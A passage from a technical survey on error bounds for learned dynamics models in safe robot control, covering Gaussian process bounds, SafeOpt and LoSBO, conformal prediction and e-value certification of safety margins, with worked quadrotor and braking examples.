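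Measured model errors are better evidence than an absence of collisions because they can show that a bound is wrong long before a failure, but they are evidence only about the states and actions in which they were measured. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that learn, warns that "small tracking errors do not prove model validity". It recommends directly monitoring the differences between predictions and observations, as well as the age of the sensor data and whether the filter still has a feasible command.

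For the vehicle with weak brakes, one full stop on an empty road would reveal more than a thousand gentle ones.

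## Bounds from Gaussian processes and the assumptions behind them

Braking to a stop once tests the brakes only on that road and at the speeds the vehicle passed through. To estimate the model error in other states, an engineer has to assume how closely the error in one state resembles the error in another. A Gaussian process uses this assumption and a set of measured errors to compute an estimate of the error at every state and a standard deviation, which is small near the data and grows with distance from them.

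### From one measurement to a bound everywhere

Jagdt, Menn and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features*, subtract the model's prediction from each observed next state and treat the difference as a noisy measurement of the model error. The engineer also has to choose a kernel, a function that sets how strongly she expects the errors at two states to vary together. A common choice is

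$$k(x,x')=s^2\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

Here *s* is the typical size of the error before any data arrive. The length scale ℓ is roughly the distance over which the error can change a lot.

Let *y* be the list of measured errors and σₙ the standard deviation of the measurement noise. The matrix *K* holds the kernel values between every pair of visited states, and the vector **k**(*x*) holds those between *x* and each visited state. The posterior mean and variance, which are the estimate and the squared standard deviation after the data, are

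$$\mu(x)=\mathbf{k}(x)^{\top}(K+\sigma_n^2I)^{-1}y,\qquad \sigma^2(x)=k(x,x)-\mathbf{k}(x)^{\top}(K+\sigma_n^2I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}(x)$$

For the invented quadrotor, we ignore velocity and count downward errors as positive. We set *s* = 1 m/s², ℓ = 0.5 m and σₙ = 0.1 m/s². The engineer measures an error of 0.6 m/s² at an altitude of 1 m. With a single measurement, the matrices reduce to numbers. If *k* is the kernel value between some altitude and 1 m, the estimated error at that altitude is 0.6*k*/1.01 and the variance is 1 − *k*²/1.01.

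| Altitude (m) | Kernel value | Estimate (m/s²) | Standard deviation (m/s²) | Estimate ± 2 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.40 | −0.2 to 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.80 | −1.2 to 2.0 |
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.99 | −1.9 to 2.1 |

At the floor, two length scales from the measurement, the range is almost as wide as it was before the flight. If the engineer had chosen a length scale of two metres, the same measurement would have given a range of −0.4 to 1.5 at the floor. The bound far from the data therefore depends mainly on the kernel.

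The formula for the variance doesn't contain *y*. For a fixed kernel, the width of the range depends on where the quadrotor has flown, not on what it measured there. A surprising measurement therefore moves the estimate but doesn't widen the range.

### One state or all of them

If the kernel is right, the error at any single altitude lies within two standard deviations of the estimate with about 95% probability. This is a pointwise bound, like that of Fisac and colleagues, but a safety proof needs a bound that holds simultaneously at all the altitudes the proof covers.

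*On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues, 2026) obtains a uniform bound, which holds at all states together, by laying a grid over the states and dividing the permitted chance of failure among the grid points. With 1,000 points and 5% in total, each point may fail with a probability of 0.005%, which requires a margin of about 4.1 standard deviations instead of the 2 needed for a single point. A million points require about 5.5. A continuity assumption covers the gaps between the points. Teutsch and colleagues note that a finer grid narrows the gaps but adds points, so the engineer has to balance the two.

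In practice, engineers often use a bound of two standard deviations, as Akametalu and colleagues did for the narrower bound in their 2014 flights. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, measured how often such a bound fails. They generated 100 random functions, drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each, and checked whether the whole function stayed within two standard deviations of the estimate. On average, it left the band somewhere for 27% of the data sets. The failure rate varied so much between functions that the band must have held almost always for some and failed almost always for others. The test was demanding because the data came from only a quarter of the range checked, but a robot that learns also relies on its bound in places it hasn't visited.

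### A bound for one fixed machine

The 95% in the quadrotor example describes an engineer who thinks of the error function as a random draw from the Gaussian process. Her quadrotor has one particular error function, and she may prefer a guarantee that treats it as fixed and regards only the measurement noise as random. Statisticians call this a frequentist bound. In the form that Jagdt and colleagues give for an ordinary Gaussian process, with probability at least 1 − δ the true error *e* satisfies

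$$|e(x)-\mu(x)|\le\beta\,\sigma(x)\ \text{ for every } x,\qquad \beta=B+\frac{R}{\sigma_n}\sqrt{2\ln\!\left(\frac1\delta\sqrt{\det\!\left(I+\frac{K}{\sigma_n^2}\right)}\right)}$$

The bound holds at every state and after every number of measurements. Extreme noise values must be no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard deviation *R*. *B* is an upper limit on the reproducing-kernel norm of the error function, a measure of how irregular that function is.

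In the quadrotor example, with *R* at 0.1 m/s² and δ at 5%, the second term of β is 3.3 after the single measurement and only 3.9 after a hundred measurements at the same altitude. If *B* is 1, β starts at about 4.3. More data shrink the standard deviation that β multiplies but do not reduce *B*.

With β at 4.3, the bound is ±0.4 m/s² at one metre and ±4.2 m/s² at the floor. The bound at the floor is oddly loose, since in this example a norm of at most 1 already limits the error to 1 m/s² everywhere, even without flight data. The looseness arises because the formula multiplies its allowance for noise by the full standard deviation, although hardly any of the uncertainty at the floor comes from noise. Teutsch and colleagues instead multiply *B* by only the part of the uncertainty that comes from not having explored, and add a separate term for noise. This gives about ±1.1 m/s² at the floor.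 Their formula also has versions for correlated noise and for noise with heavier tails than a bell curve, but it still requires *B*.

### What the norm measures

Every kernel defines a collection of functions, called its reproducing-kernel Hilbert space, made up of sums of copies of the kernel centred at different states, together with the limits of such sums. If the function is a finite sum with coefficients αᵢ and centres *x*ᵢ, its squared norm is

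$$\lVert e\rVert^2=\sum_i\sum_j\alpha_i\,\alpha_j\,k(x_i,x_j)$$

This is easy to evaluate for a function written in that form, but it reveals little about what makes the norm large. *Informative Path Planning with Gaussian Processes* (2026) instead splits the function into patterns that range from slow to rapid, with amplitudes *w*ⱼ. The squared norm is then the sum of *w*ⱼ²/λⱼ, where the kernel determines the weights λⱼ. These weights are small for rapid patterns, so even a rapid pattern with a small amplitude can add a lot to the norm.

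How much it adds is hard to guess. Jagdt and colleagues use weights that fall with frequency as those of the squared-exponential kernel do. With these weights and a length scale of half a metre, a ripple with a half-metre wavelength has about 1,600 times the norm of an equally high ripple with a one-metre wavelength.

The norm also depends on the kernel. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) list exact values for some simple functions on the interval from −1 to 1 in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*. The norm of *x*² is 1.6 under the roughest of their three kernels and 3.6 under the smoothest. For sin(2π*x*), it increases from 4.5 to 64.7. A function with a sharp corner can have a finite norm under the roughest kernel and an infinite norm under the other two.

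### SafeOpt with the wrong norm

SafeOpt relies on such a bound to certify each setting before trying it. Fiedler and colleagues found that every implementation they knew of had replaced the formula for β with a shortcut, often a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. They blame earlier versions of the formula, which were often too conservative to use. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, for instance, gives a formula for β that includes *B*, and describes β as a trade-off between conservative exploration and the probability of visiting unsafe states. Fiedler and colleagues report that its implementation set β to 2.

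To measure the effect of this, they ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 random functions whose true norm was 10, with 20 trials per run and δ set to 1%. The last row of the table shows LoSBO, their own alternative, which does not use the norm for safety.

| Method | Runs that never got started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β fixed at 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
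| Formula with *B* = 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Formula with *B* = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0 | 0 | 82.45% |
| Formula with *B* = 20 | 68.34% | 0 | 0 | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0 | 0 | 90.90% |

Final performance is how far the search got from the safety threshold towards the best possible value.

In the row for *B* = 2.5, more than one run in eight was unsafe on the worst function, even though the average of 0.859% is below the permitted failure rate of 1%. The guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately. An engineer has one machine and can't know whether it resembles the average function or the worst one.

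With the correct norm, none of a million runs was unsafe, but nearly a third never explored at all, so the formula is evidently cautious even when all its inputs are right. Doubling the norm stopped more than two thirds of the runs. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a norm five times too large left SafeOpt with no setting it was allowed to try.

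A correct norm doesn't help if the kernel is wrong. When Fiedler and colleagues gave the Gaussian process a length scale four times too long, around a tenth of the runs became unsafe. (They report 12.57% overall and 9.43% for the worst function, which can't both be right.)

### Why engineers can't supply the norm

Fiedler and colleagues argue that nobody can currently derive *B* from the kind of knowledge engineers have. They review several ways to express the norm. Some work for any kernel and compute the norm from the function's values on finer and finer grids, but they require exact values, and a finite grid gives only a lower bound. Others use frequencies or weighted patterns. These explain what the norm penalizes, but to calculate the norm from them, an engineer would have to know how strongly every frequency or pattern contributes to an error she hasn't measured. Fiedler and colleagues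 know of no practically relevant case in which anyone has turned realistic prior knowledge into a concrete upper bound on the norm.

Many other uses of kernels avoid this problem because their theory only requires the norm to be finite. SafeOpt needs a value for the norm before the first trial, since a strict safety requirement leaves no period for tuning it.

Choosing a huge value to be safe doesn't work either. Exploration stops, as the experiments showed, and without a sense of scale, an engineer can't tell whether a value like 10 is large enough to be safe.

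SafeOpt has nevertheless worked well on real robots. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that in practice such algorithms behave cautiously but don't enforce hard safety constraints. That seems a fair reading of the table, where most runs stayed safe even when the norm was badly understated.

### Replacing the norm with a slope limit

Their remedy separates safety from the Gaussian process. LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization, needs a Lipschitz constant *L* for the quantity that must stay above the safety threshold, and a limit *E* on the measurement noise. If the machine has tried setting *z* and measured a margin *y* above the threshold, LoSBO also permits any setting *a* for which

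$$y-E-L\,\lvert z-a\rvert\ge 0$$

The proof is that the true margin at *z* is at least *y* − *E*, and between *z* and *a* it can fall by at most *L* times the distance. If both limits are valid, every permitted setting is safe with certainty, not just with high probability.

For the vehicle that brakes for a wall, *L* was 4 metres for each extra 1 m/s of starting speed. A run at 5 m/s stopped 8.3 metres from the wall. If the distance reading can be wrong by half a metre, the next run may start at up to just under 7 m/s, compared with 7.1 m/s for a perfect reading.

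LoSBO uses the Gaussian process only to choose which permitted setting to try next. A poor kernel or a badly chosen β may waste trials but can't make a permitted setting unsafe, so the engineer can adjust both freely. However, SafeOpt's proof that exploration will eventually succeed does not apply to LoSBO. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly in some pathological cases, though they saw none in their experiments.

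When a safe setting's true value is close to the threshold, noise can push the reading below it, and an operator might respond with an emergency stop. In their experiments, they therefore set *E* to twice the true noise limit, which prevents these false alarms but makes the method somewhat more conservative.

LoSBO's results in the table are better than those of SafeOpt with the correct norm, but they don't show that a Lipschitz constant is easier to find than the norm. Fiedler and colleagues computed *L* from the test functions and added 10%, which an engineer can't do with a real machine.

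### Is a slope limit easier to judge?

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) wrote a follow-up for control engineers, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*. They acknowledge that LoSBO depends on its two limits and that practitioners have to judge them case by case. They suggest that a Lipschitz constant can come from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation.

So the remedy replaces one unverifiable assumption with another. Earlier sections showed that no finite set of measurements can establish a Lipschitz constant, and Tokmak and colleagues call estimating it "similarly nontrivial" to estimating the norm. There is still a good argument for the exchange. With a smooth kernel such as the squared-exponential, a limit on the norm implies that the error can't change faster than *Bs*/ℓ, which is 2 m/s² per metre in the quadrotor example. That slope limit doesn't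 imply a limit on the norm, because a function with a corner can have a gentle slope and an infinite norm. The slope limit is therefore the weaker assumption. The comparison fails for some rougher kernels, which allow functions with a finite norm and an unlimited slope.

It is also an assumption that others can dispute. At speed *v* and deceleration *a*, each extra 1 m/s lengthens the stop by about *v*/*a* metres. If the vehicle never exceeds 10 m/s and its brakes always deliver at least 2.5 m/s², then *L* is at most 4 metres per m/s. A mechanic could challenge the braking figure, but it is hard to see how anyone would challenge a norm of 10.

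But this derivation starts from a limit on how far the brakes may fall short of the model, which is the kind of bound the engineer hoped to get from data. Without any test runs, that limit would permit 7.9 m/s from 12.5 metres. Three runs under the expansion rule raise the permitted speed to only 8.5 m/s, so most of the guarantee still comes from what the engineer knew beforehand.

In other problems, the Lipschitz constant may be too large to be useful. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system whose state is multiplied by a fixed number at every step, with a reward that depends on its distance from equilibrium. With a multiplier of 0.9999 the state decays, and with 1.0001 it grows without limit. After 100,000 steps from a starting value of 1, the state is about 0.00005 with the smaller multiplier and about 22,000 with the larger. Any valid Lipschitz constant over that range would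 be around a hundred million, and LoSBO would hardly be able to explore. Steep changes like this occur at the border between stable and unstable controllers, where a tuning method needs its safety rule.

LoSBO assumes a limit on the error in every reading. This is a stronger assumption than the one it replaces, because the frequentist formula allows Gaussian noise, which has no limit.

### When the length scale is unknown

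LoSBO tunes settings, so engineers who want an error bound at every state may still prefer a Gaussian process. They must then set the kernel's parameters, and they usually pick the length scale that makes the data most probable. Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2022), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, warn that with little data, short and long length scales may explain the measurements about equally well. If the engineers pick a long one, the bound will be too narrow away from the data.

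Their solution is Bayesian. The engineer states a prior distribution over length scales, updates it with the data, and takes an interval from ℓ′ to ℓ″ that contains the true length scale with probability 1 − δ. She then uses the standard deviation for the shortest length scale, ℓ′, which is the most cautious, and multiplies it by a factor large enough to cover every other length scale in the interval. With one state variable and *s* equal to 1, the factor is

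$$\sqrt{\frac{\ell''}{\ell'}}\left(b+\frac{2\lVert y\rVert}{\sigma_n}\right)$$

where *b* is the largest factor that would be needed if the length scale were known. If each of those bounds would hold with probability 1 − ρ, the combined bound holds at all states with probability (1 − δ)(1 − ρ).

In the quadrotor example, suppose the interval runs from half a metre to two metres and *b* is 4. With the single measurement of 0.6 m/s², the factor is 2 × (4 + 12), or 32. Even at one metre, where the engineer has measured the error to within about 0.1 m/s², the guaranteed bound is ±3.2 m/s².

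Capone and colleagues agree that the theoretical factor is far too large for practical use. Their experiments kept the cautious standard deviation but set the scaling parameter to 2. On data from a robot arm with 21 inputs and 850 training points, 8% of the test points fell outside the resulting bound, compared with 98% for the usual method. With 10,000 training points, the figures were 1% and 97%. The improvement was smaller on house prices, where 35% of the test points still fell outside with 450 training points. The method clearly beats picking a single length scale, but the experiments don't test the theorem because they didn't use its factor.

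The theorem also assumes that the error function is a sample from a Gaussian process whose length scale is drawn from the engineer's prior. Capone and colleagues say their approach has no direct counterpart for a fixed function with a bounded norm, and they see this as a reason to prefer the Bayesian view. An engineer with only one quadrotor might worry that the guarantee depends on the prior.

### Estimating the norm from data

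Recent work has improved the frequentist bound, but the bound still depends on *B*. Exact Gaussian process calculations take about eight times as long when the data doubles. Jagdt and colleagues avoid this by approximating the kernel with a limited number of waves and adding the approximation error to the bound. Like Teutsch and colleagues, they assume that the engineer knows *B*. Other researchers have tried to estimate it.

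Tokmak and colleagues generate 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far, compute the norm of each, discard the few largest norms, and use the largest remaining one as *B*. They repeat this after every trial, so the estimate tightens as data accumulate. They also estimate separate norms for small regions around the tested settings, because the function may be much smoother there than in the unsafe regions the search avoids.

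In a test on 200 artificial functions, the method underestimated the norm twice, while the theory allowed about 20 underestimates. On six simulated control tasks, it improved the controller without a violation, while SafeOpt with a small guessed norm crashed a simulated lunar lander. It also tuned a real pendulum in 30 trials, all of them safe.

The guarantee assumes that the true norm and the random norms are independent draws from the same distribution. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this places a prior on the unknown function. Their 200 test functions were also random sums of kernels, much like the ones the method generates, so the test covers a case where the assumption is nearly true. The pendulum is better evidence because its physics was not designed to fit the method, but it is only one machine.

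The smoothest function that passes through all the measurements has a norm no larger than the true function's, and this norm rises as the measurements get denser. For certain kernels, theory gives the rate at which the gap closes. Wenzel and colleagues fit a curve to the rising norms and extrapolate to its limit. One version of their method estimates the true norm, and another estimates an upper bound on it.

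The results are very accurate. For sin(2π*x*) under the roughest kernel, the true norm is 4.49880 and the second version gives 4.49873. The error is negligible for an estimate, but the value is slightly too low, so this version does not guarantee an upper bound. This contradicts Wenzel and colleagues' statement that it always gave an upper bound where they knew the true norm. They call the algorithms "to some extent heuristic" because the theory concerns the limit of ever denser data and any real data set is finite.

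The method needs noise-free function values on a dense grid. Wenzel and colleagues used up to 513 points for functions of one variable and 6,561 for functions of two. In their control example, they approximated a slow controller for a chemical reactor with a faster one. With the estimated norm, the error bound held at every point of the fine grid they checked. The example suits the method because each value came from running a program, which is safe at any state. By contrast, an engineer can learn a quadrotor's model error near the floor only by flying there, and she needs the bound to decide whether to do so.

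## Bounds calibrated on observed errors

Conformal prediction needs neither a kernel nor a norm, but it bounds only the next error, and only if that error arises in the same way as the errors already recorded. A Gaussian process needs both because it describes the model error in places where nobody has measured it.

### Ranking the held-out errors

The engineer first fits her model and then tests it on flight data that played no part in the fitting. Suppose she makes nine held-out predictions of the quadrotor's acceleration and sorts the errors by size, in m/s²:

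0.08, 0.12, 0.19, 0.27, 0.31, 0.38, 0.45, 0.52, 0.66

As with the 99 errors earlier, the next error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, here one of ten, so the eighth smallest error, 0.52 m/s², is an 80% bound. For *n* held-out errors and a permitted miss rate α, the bound is the *k*th smallest error, where

$$k=\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. A 90% bound is the ninth error, 0.66 m/s². A 95% bound would be the tenth, which doesn't exist, so the method can only return an infinite bound. In general, a finite bound takes at least 1/α − 1 held-out errors. The miss rate of 0.25% per step needed for twenty safe steps takes at least 399.

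The engineer can also rank a score other than the raw error. Gibbs and Candès describe one that measures how far an outcome falls outside a predicted range. She could also divide each error by a Gaussian process's standard deviation at that state and rank the ratios. Her bound at each state is then the ratio she picks times the standard deviation there. The ratio replaces β from the Gaussian-process bound, and she doesn't need to know a norm to choose it. This bound varies from state to state, but its 80% coverage is still an average over the kinds of state in her data.

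The 80% is also an average over calibration sets, and true coverage varies much more between sets of nine errors than between sets of 99. If the errors vary continuously, its standard deviation is 12 percentage points with nine errors and 2 with 99. With nine, about one engineer in fourteen would get a bound that covers less than 60% of future errors. More data reduces this variation. For independent draws from one distribution, a formula from Gui and colleagues bounds the average gap between true and stated coverage at about half a percentage point after 10,000 observations.

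### When the controller responds to the bound

More data doesn't help if the new errors arise differently from the old ones, and a controller that uses the bound can cause that difference. Suppose the brakes of the vehicle facing the wall fade as they heat up. In any stop, the deceleration falls short of the model's prediction by 0.2 m/s² for each 1 m/s of starting speed, give or take 0.2 m/s². The engineer starts with a bound of 4 m/s², which permits a speed of 5 m/s at 12.5 metres from the wall. She records 99 stops from that speed. The shortfalls lie between 0.8 and 1.2 m/s², so the 95% bound is about 1.2 m/s².

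With the new bound, the filter permits 9.7 m/s. From that speed the shortfall is about 1.9 m/s² and never less than 1.7, so the bound fails on every stop instead of on one in twenty. The vehicle hits the wall at about 4 m/s. All 99 measurements were accurate, but they were taken when the vehicle drove at 5 m/s, and using the bound raised its speed to 9.7 m/s.

She could recalibrate with stops from the higher speed, on an empty road. That would widen the bound and lower the permitted speed, which would change the errors again. In this example the permitted speed settles at about 8.7 m/s, but only after an earlier bound has permitted a speed that was too high.

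Gibbs and Candès review two corrections for a change of distribution. The first gives more weight to calibration errors from conditions that have become more common, which requires a good estimate of how much more common they are. That correction can't help here, because none of the 99 stops started at 9.7 m/s. The second widens the bound to cover every distribution within a set distance of the old one, and someone has to choose that distance.

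### Adjusting the bound after every miss

Adaptive conformal inference, Gibbs and Candès's own method, keeps the ranking but changes the miss rate it aims for after every observation:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-m_t)$$

Here α is the target miss rate, αₜ is the working rate that determines the bound at step *t*, and γ is the step size. The number *m*ₜ is 1 if the error exceeded the bound (a miss) and 0 otherwise. With the target of 10% and step size of 0.005 from the stock-market example, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.45 percentage points, and each step without a miss raises it by 0.05 points.

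The long-run guarantee follows from adding up these changes. A working rate below zero gives an infinite bound, so the rate never falls below −0.5%. If it starts at 10%, the number of misses can never exceed a tenth of the observations by more than 21, whatever the data. By the same argument, it can't fall short of a tenth by more than 181.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of twelve stocks, and it performed well on all of them. They show four on which a fixed miss rate clearly failed. For one of these, the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the fixed method failed to cover the volatility during the 2008 financial crisis.

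Even with a miss rate of 10%, all the misses can occur at the dangerous moments. Suppose a quadrotor repeats a cycle of 90 predictions high in the room, where the model error is 0.5 m/s² downward, and 10 near the floor, where it is 2.5 m/s². The bound holds for all 90 predictions high in the room, while the working rate climbs from 10% to 14.5%, then fails for all 10 near the floor, which brings the working rate back to 10%. Because a tenth of the recorded errors are 2.5 m/s² and the working rate never falls below 10%, the bound stays at 0.5 m/s² throughout.

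The miss rate is exactly on target, but the bound fails every time the quadrotor is near the floor. A filter that relied on this bound would start braking a 2 m/s descent 0.44 metres above the floor, when the quadrotor needs 0.8 metres to stop. A separate calibration for low altitudes would fix this example, but the engineer would have to know beforehand which states to separate.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes average coverage over a stream of data as a weaker guarantee. Gibbs and Candès's follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), also bounds performance over short periods. This can be read as a bound on coverage only if the probability of a hit is assumed to change smoothly with the working rate.

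Tight control of the average miss rate sometimes requires wider bounds than ideal, even when the data are well behaved. Over 10,000 independent observations, an ideal 10% bound would miss about 1,000 times, with a standard deviation of 30. Adaptive conformal inference may exceed 1,000 misses by at most 21, so it sometimes has to widen its bound to keep the count down. Gui and colleagues' own algorithm avoids most of this widening by allowing a deviation that grows with the square root of the number of observations. It uses ordinary conformal bounds and departs from them only when the count would otherwise break its limit.

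### Safe optimization with a quota of failures

Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, used the same kind of running count to remove SafeOpt's need for an assumed bound on the norm. Their method, SAFE-BOCP, keeps SafeOpt's pessimistic estimates but raises β after an unsafe trial and lowers it after a safe one. If the count gets too high, β becomes infinite, and the algorithm may try only settings the engineer knew to be safe at the start.

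The share of unsafe trials therefore can't exceed the engineer's quota, even if the kernel is wrong. She needs at least one safe setting and a way to tell whether each trial was safe. If her readings are noisy, she also needs a limit on how likely large noise values are, and the guarantee then holds with a chosen probability.

In one simulation, the Gaussian process had a length scale three times too long, and the quota allowed up to 30% of the 50 trials to be unsafe. SAFE-BOCP stayed within the quota throughout and reached 97.5% of the best possible value by trial 20. SafeOpt, which is designed to avoid all unsafe trials, had a violation rate above 30% for much of the early search and levelled off at 94.5%. With the right kernel and a large enough norm, SafeOpt had no unsafe trials and reached about 83% of the best value in 20 trials. SAFE-BOCP did slightly better, reaching 84.5% with a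 quota of 10%, or two unsafe trials.

Zhang and colleagues also applied both methods to film recommendations, where a trial is unsafe if the user rates the film below 4 out of 5. A quota suits this problem well because fifteen bad recommendations out of fifty may be acceptable. The same quota would be unacceptable if each unsafe trial were a crash, and SAFE-BOCP can detect that β is too small only after a trial has failed.

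### Calibrating a learned safety value

Conformal methods can also address the second source of error in reachability analysis, which arises when a neural network approximates the safety value function. In *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, Jang and Xiao (2026) warn that these errors can go in either direction, so a network can mark unsafe states as safe without any warning. They design their network so that the remaining error is on the cautious side.

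Other methods keep the network and calibrate how the filter uses it. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, 2025) uses conformal prediction to decide when to switch from the ordinary controller to the learned safe policy. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) adjusts the switching threshold during operation. Its guarantee concerns the average rate, over time, of actions that the learned value function classifies as unsafe, so it depends on the same function whose accuracy is in doubt.

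In *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn*, Deglurkar, Smith and colleagues (2026) correct the value function itself. In their simulated race, one drone has to overtake another on the way to a gate. The state has 12 variables. The learned set contains the states from which the drone's policy will succeed without breaking a constraint. They check a state by simulating the policy from it for 30 steps.

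Deglurkar and colleagues run fewer simulations by checking only the states where an error seems most likely, such as those near the edge of the set. But each choice depends on earlier results, so the checked states aren't exchangeable. They therefore calibrate their guess of where the errors are by using conformal prediction on a separate random sample. They get the final guarantee from an existing algorithm, Pick-to-Learn, which repeatedly adds the worst-predicted state to the training data until no large errors remain. The fewer states it has to add, the lower the error it can guarantee on new states.

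When two of the 12 variables could vary, the method limited the share of misclassified states to about 2%. An earlier method achieved 0.3% in one of these tests, but it used more samples than any other method. The new method's limit was lower with four variables, at 1.2%, but Deglurkar and colleagues had lowered the confidence level of the conformal step from 95% to 85%. The averages also exclude runs that needed more than 70 rounds.

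A 2% limit on misclassified states applies to states drawn uniformly from the region under test, so all the errors could lie along the edge of the safe set, where a safety filter acts. The proof also doesn't appear to account for the calibration sample's role in selecting the final value function. The algorithm usually stops once the errors on that sample have disappeared, but ordinary conformal prediction requires a sample that played no part in the selection.

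### Certifying a smaller margin with e-values

In October 2026, Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann proposed replacing conformal prediction when a controller's choices affect its own data. Their method, in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, starts from a robustness margin the engineer knows to be safe and looks for a smaller one.

At every step, the method records the barrier loss, which is how far the barrier function falls below its predicted value. If the loss never exceeds the margin, the system stays safe. The exceedance risk of a margin is the probability that the next loss will exceed it, given everything that has happened so far.

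A candidate margin can be tested with a bet. A sceptic claims that the margin's exceedance risk is at least 10% at every step, and a gambler bets against the claim. Each step without an exceedance multiplies her money by 1.05, and each exceedance multiplies it by 0.55. If the risk is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, and if the risk is higher, the average is lower. So if the sceptic is right, she can't expect to gain, and the probability that her money ever reaches 20 times her original stake is at most 5%. If it does reach that level, she rejects the claim. With no exceedances, this happens after 62 steps, when she has 20.6 times her stake.

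Statisticians call the gambler's money an e-value. In general, it changes by the rule

$$E_{t+1}=E_t\,\big[1+\lambda(\alpha-Z_t)\big]$$

where *Z*ₜ is 1 if the loss exceeds the candidate margin and 0 otherwise, α is the risk under test, and λ sets the size of the bet. The example uses λ = ½, with which one exceedance cancels about 12 clean steps. With the largest permitted bet, 29 clean steps would be enough, but a single exceedance would leave the gambler with nothing for the rest of the test. Trakas and colleagues avoid having to pick one λ by averaging the results of several.

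The 5% limit on the chance of error applies to the whole run, so the engineer may check the total after every step and stop as soon as it reaches 20. The argument doesn't require exchangeable data, because it conditions each step on the past, including everything the controller has done. The 5% limit also applies to all the candidate margins together. A larger margin is never exceeded more often than a smaller one, so the method can test several margins at the same threshold without adding up their chances of error.

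A certificate shows only that the exceedance risk was below the tested level at some point during the test. On day 725 of an example with synthetic stock prices, after 21 exceedances, the method certified a margin of 2.3% for daily losses. The risk later rose above the tested level of 5%.

Before using a certified margin, the controller therefore adds the test level to an upper bound on how much the risk can have risen since the test. If the test level was 25% and the overall limit is 30%, it may use the margin only while the possible rise is at most 5 percentage points. It uses the smallest margin that qualifies and returns to the starting margin when none does. New tests begin at regular intervals because recently certified margins are more likely to qualify. Trakas and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability, the exceedance risk of the margin in use stays within the overall limit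 at every step.

### A robot in a corridor

The simulated robot drove past eight cones in a corridor 15 metres long and 2 metres wide. Every 0.1 seconds, a random displacement of up to 2 centimetres moved it off its predicted path, and the typical size of the displacement changed over time. The table gives averages over 200 runs per method, with a test level of 25%, an overall limit of 30% and a 20% chance of exceeding that limit. Quantile tracking, a method related to adaptive conformal inference, adjusts the margin directly.

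| Method | Average margin (starting margin = 1) | Time to goal (s) | Steps violating the barrier condition | Runs in which the risk passed 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0 | 32.4 | 28.0% | 100% |
| Starting margin throughout | 1 | 35.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 0.22 | 33.1 | 17.7% | 100% |
| Quantile tracking | 0.30 | 33.4 | 15.2% | 100% |
| E-values, crude limit on rising risk | 0.79 | 35.1 | 2.6% | 0 |
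| E-values, refined limit on rising risk | 0.50 | 33.9 | 9.7% | 0 |

Adaptive conformal inference kept the average risk well below 30%, but the highest risk in a run averaged 57%. The refined e-value method cut the delay caused by the starting margin from 3.5 seconds to 1.5 and never exceeded the limit. In a simulated maze, the risk passed 30% in 99.5% of runs with adaptive conformal inference, 65.5% with quantile tracking and none with e-values.

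A risk of 30% per step is still a weak promise for a drive of more than 300 steps. If δ is the permitted chance of breaking the overall limit α₀, and no certificate can arrive before step *n*₀, then Trakas and colleagues' bound for *T* > *n*₀ is

$$P(\text{unsafe within } T \text{ steps})\;\le\;\delta+1-(1-\alpha_0)^{T-n_0}$$

or 1, if that is smaller. With the settings in the table, *n*₀ is 7. The bound is 50% at step 8 and reaches 100% at step 12, which is 1.2 seconds into a drive of 34.

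To get it down to 5% for the whole drive, with δ at 1%, the engineer would have to set α₀ at about 0.012%. The first certificate would then take about 38,000 steps without an exceedance, or more than an hour of driving, so the robot would finish its first hundred trips on the starting margin. The robot did much better than the bound, since a loss that exceeds the margin doesn't necessarily take it out of the safe set. Every run with certified margins reached the goal without touching an obstacle.

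### The starting margin and the rise in risk

The proof depends on two assumptions. The first is that no loss can exceed the starting margin. This is true by construction in the simulation, because the displacement is never more than 2 centimetres and the barrier function can't fall by more than the distance the robot moves. On a real robot, the engineer would need a valid bound on the model error before the first test, but she was hoping to get that bound from data. The method can only tighten a bound she already has. If the starting margin is too small, the controller's fallback is unsafe too.

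The starting margin must also leave the filter at least one permitted action in every state. For example, the method can't be used on a quadrotor if the only trustworthy bound leaves its safe set empty.

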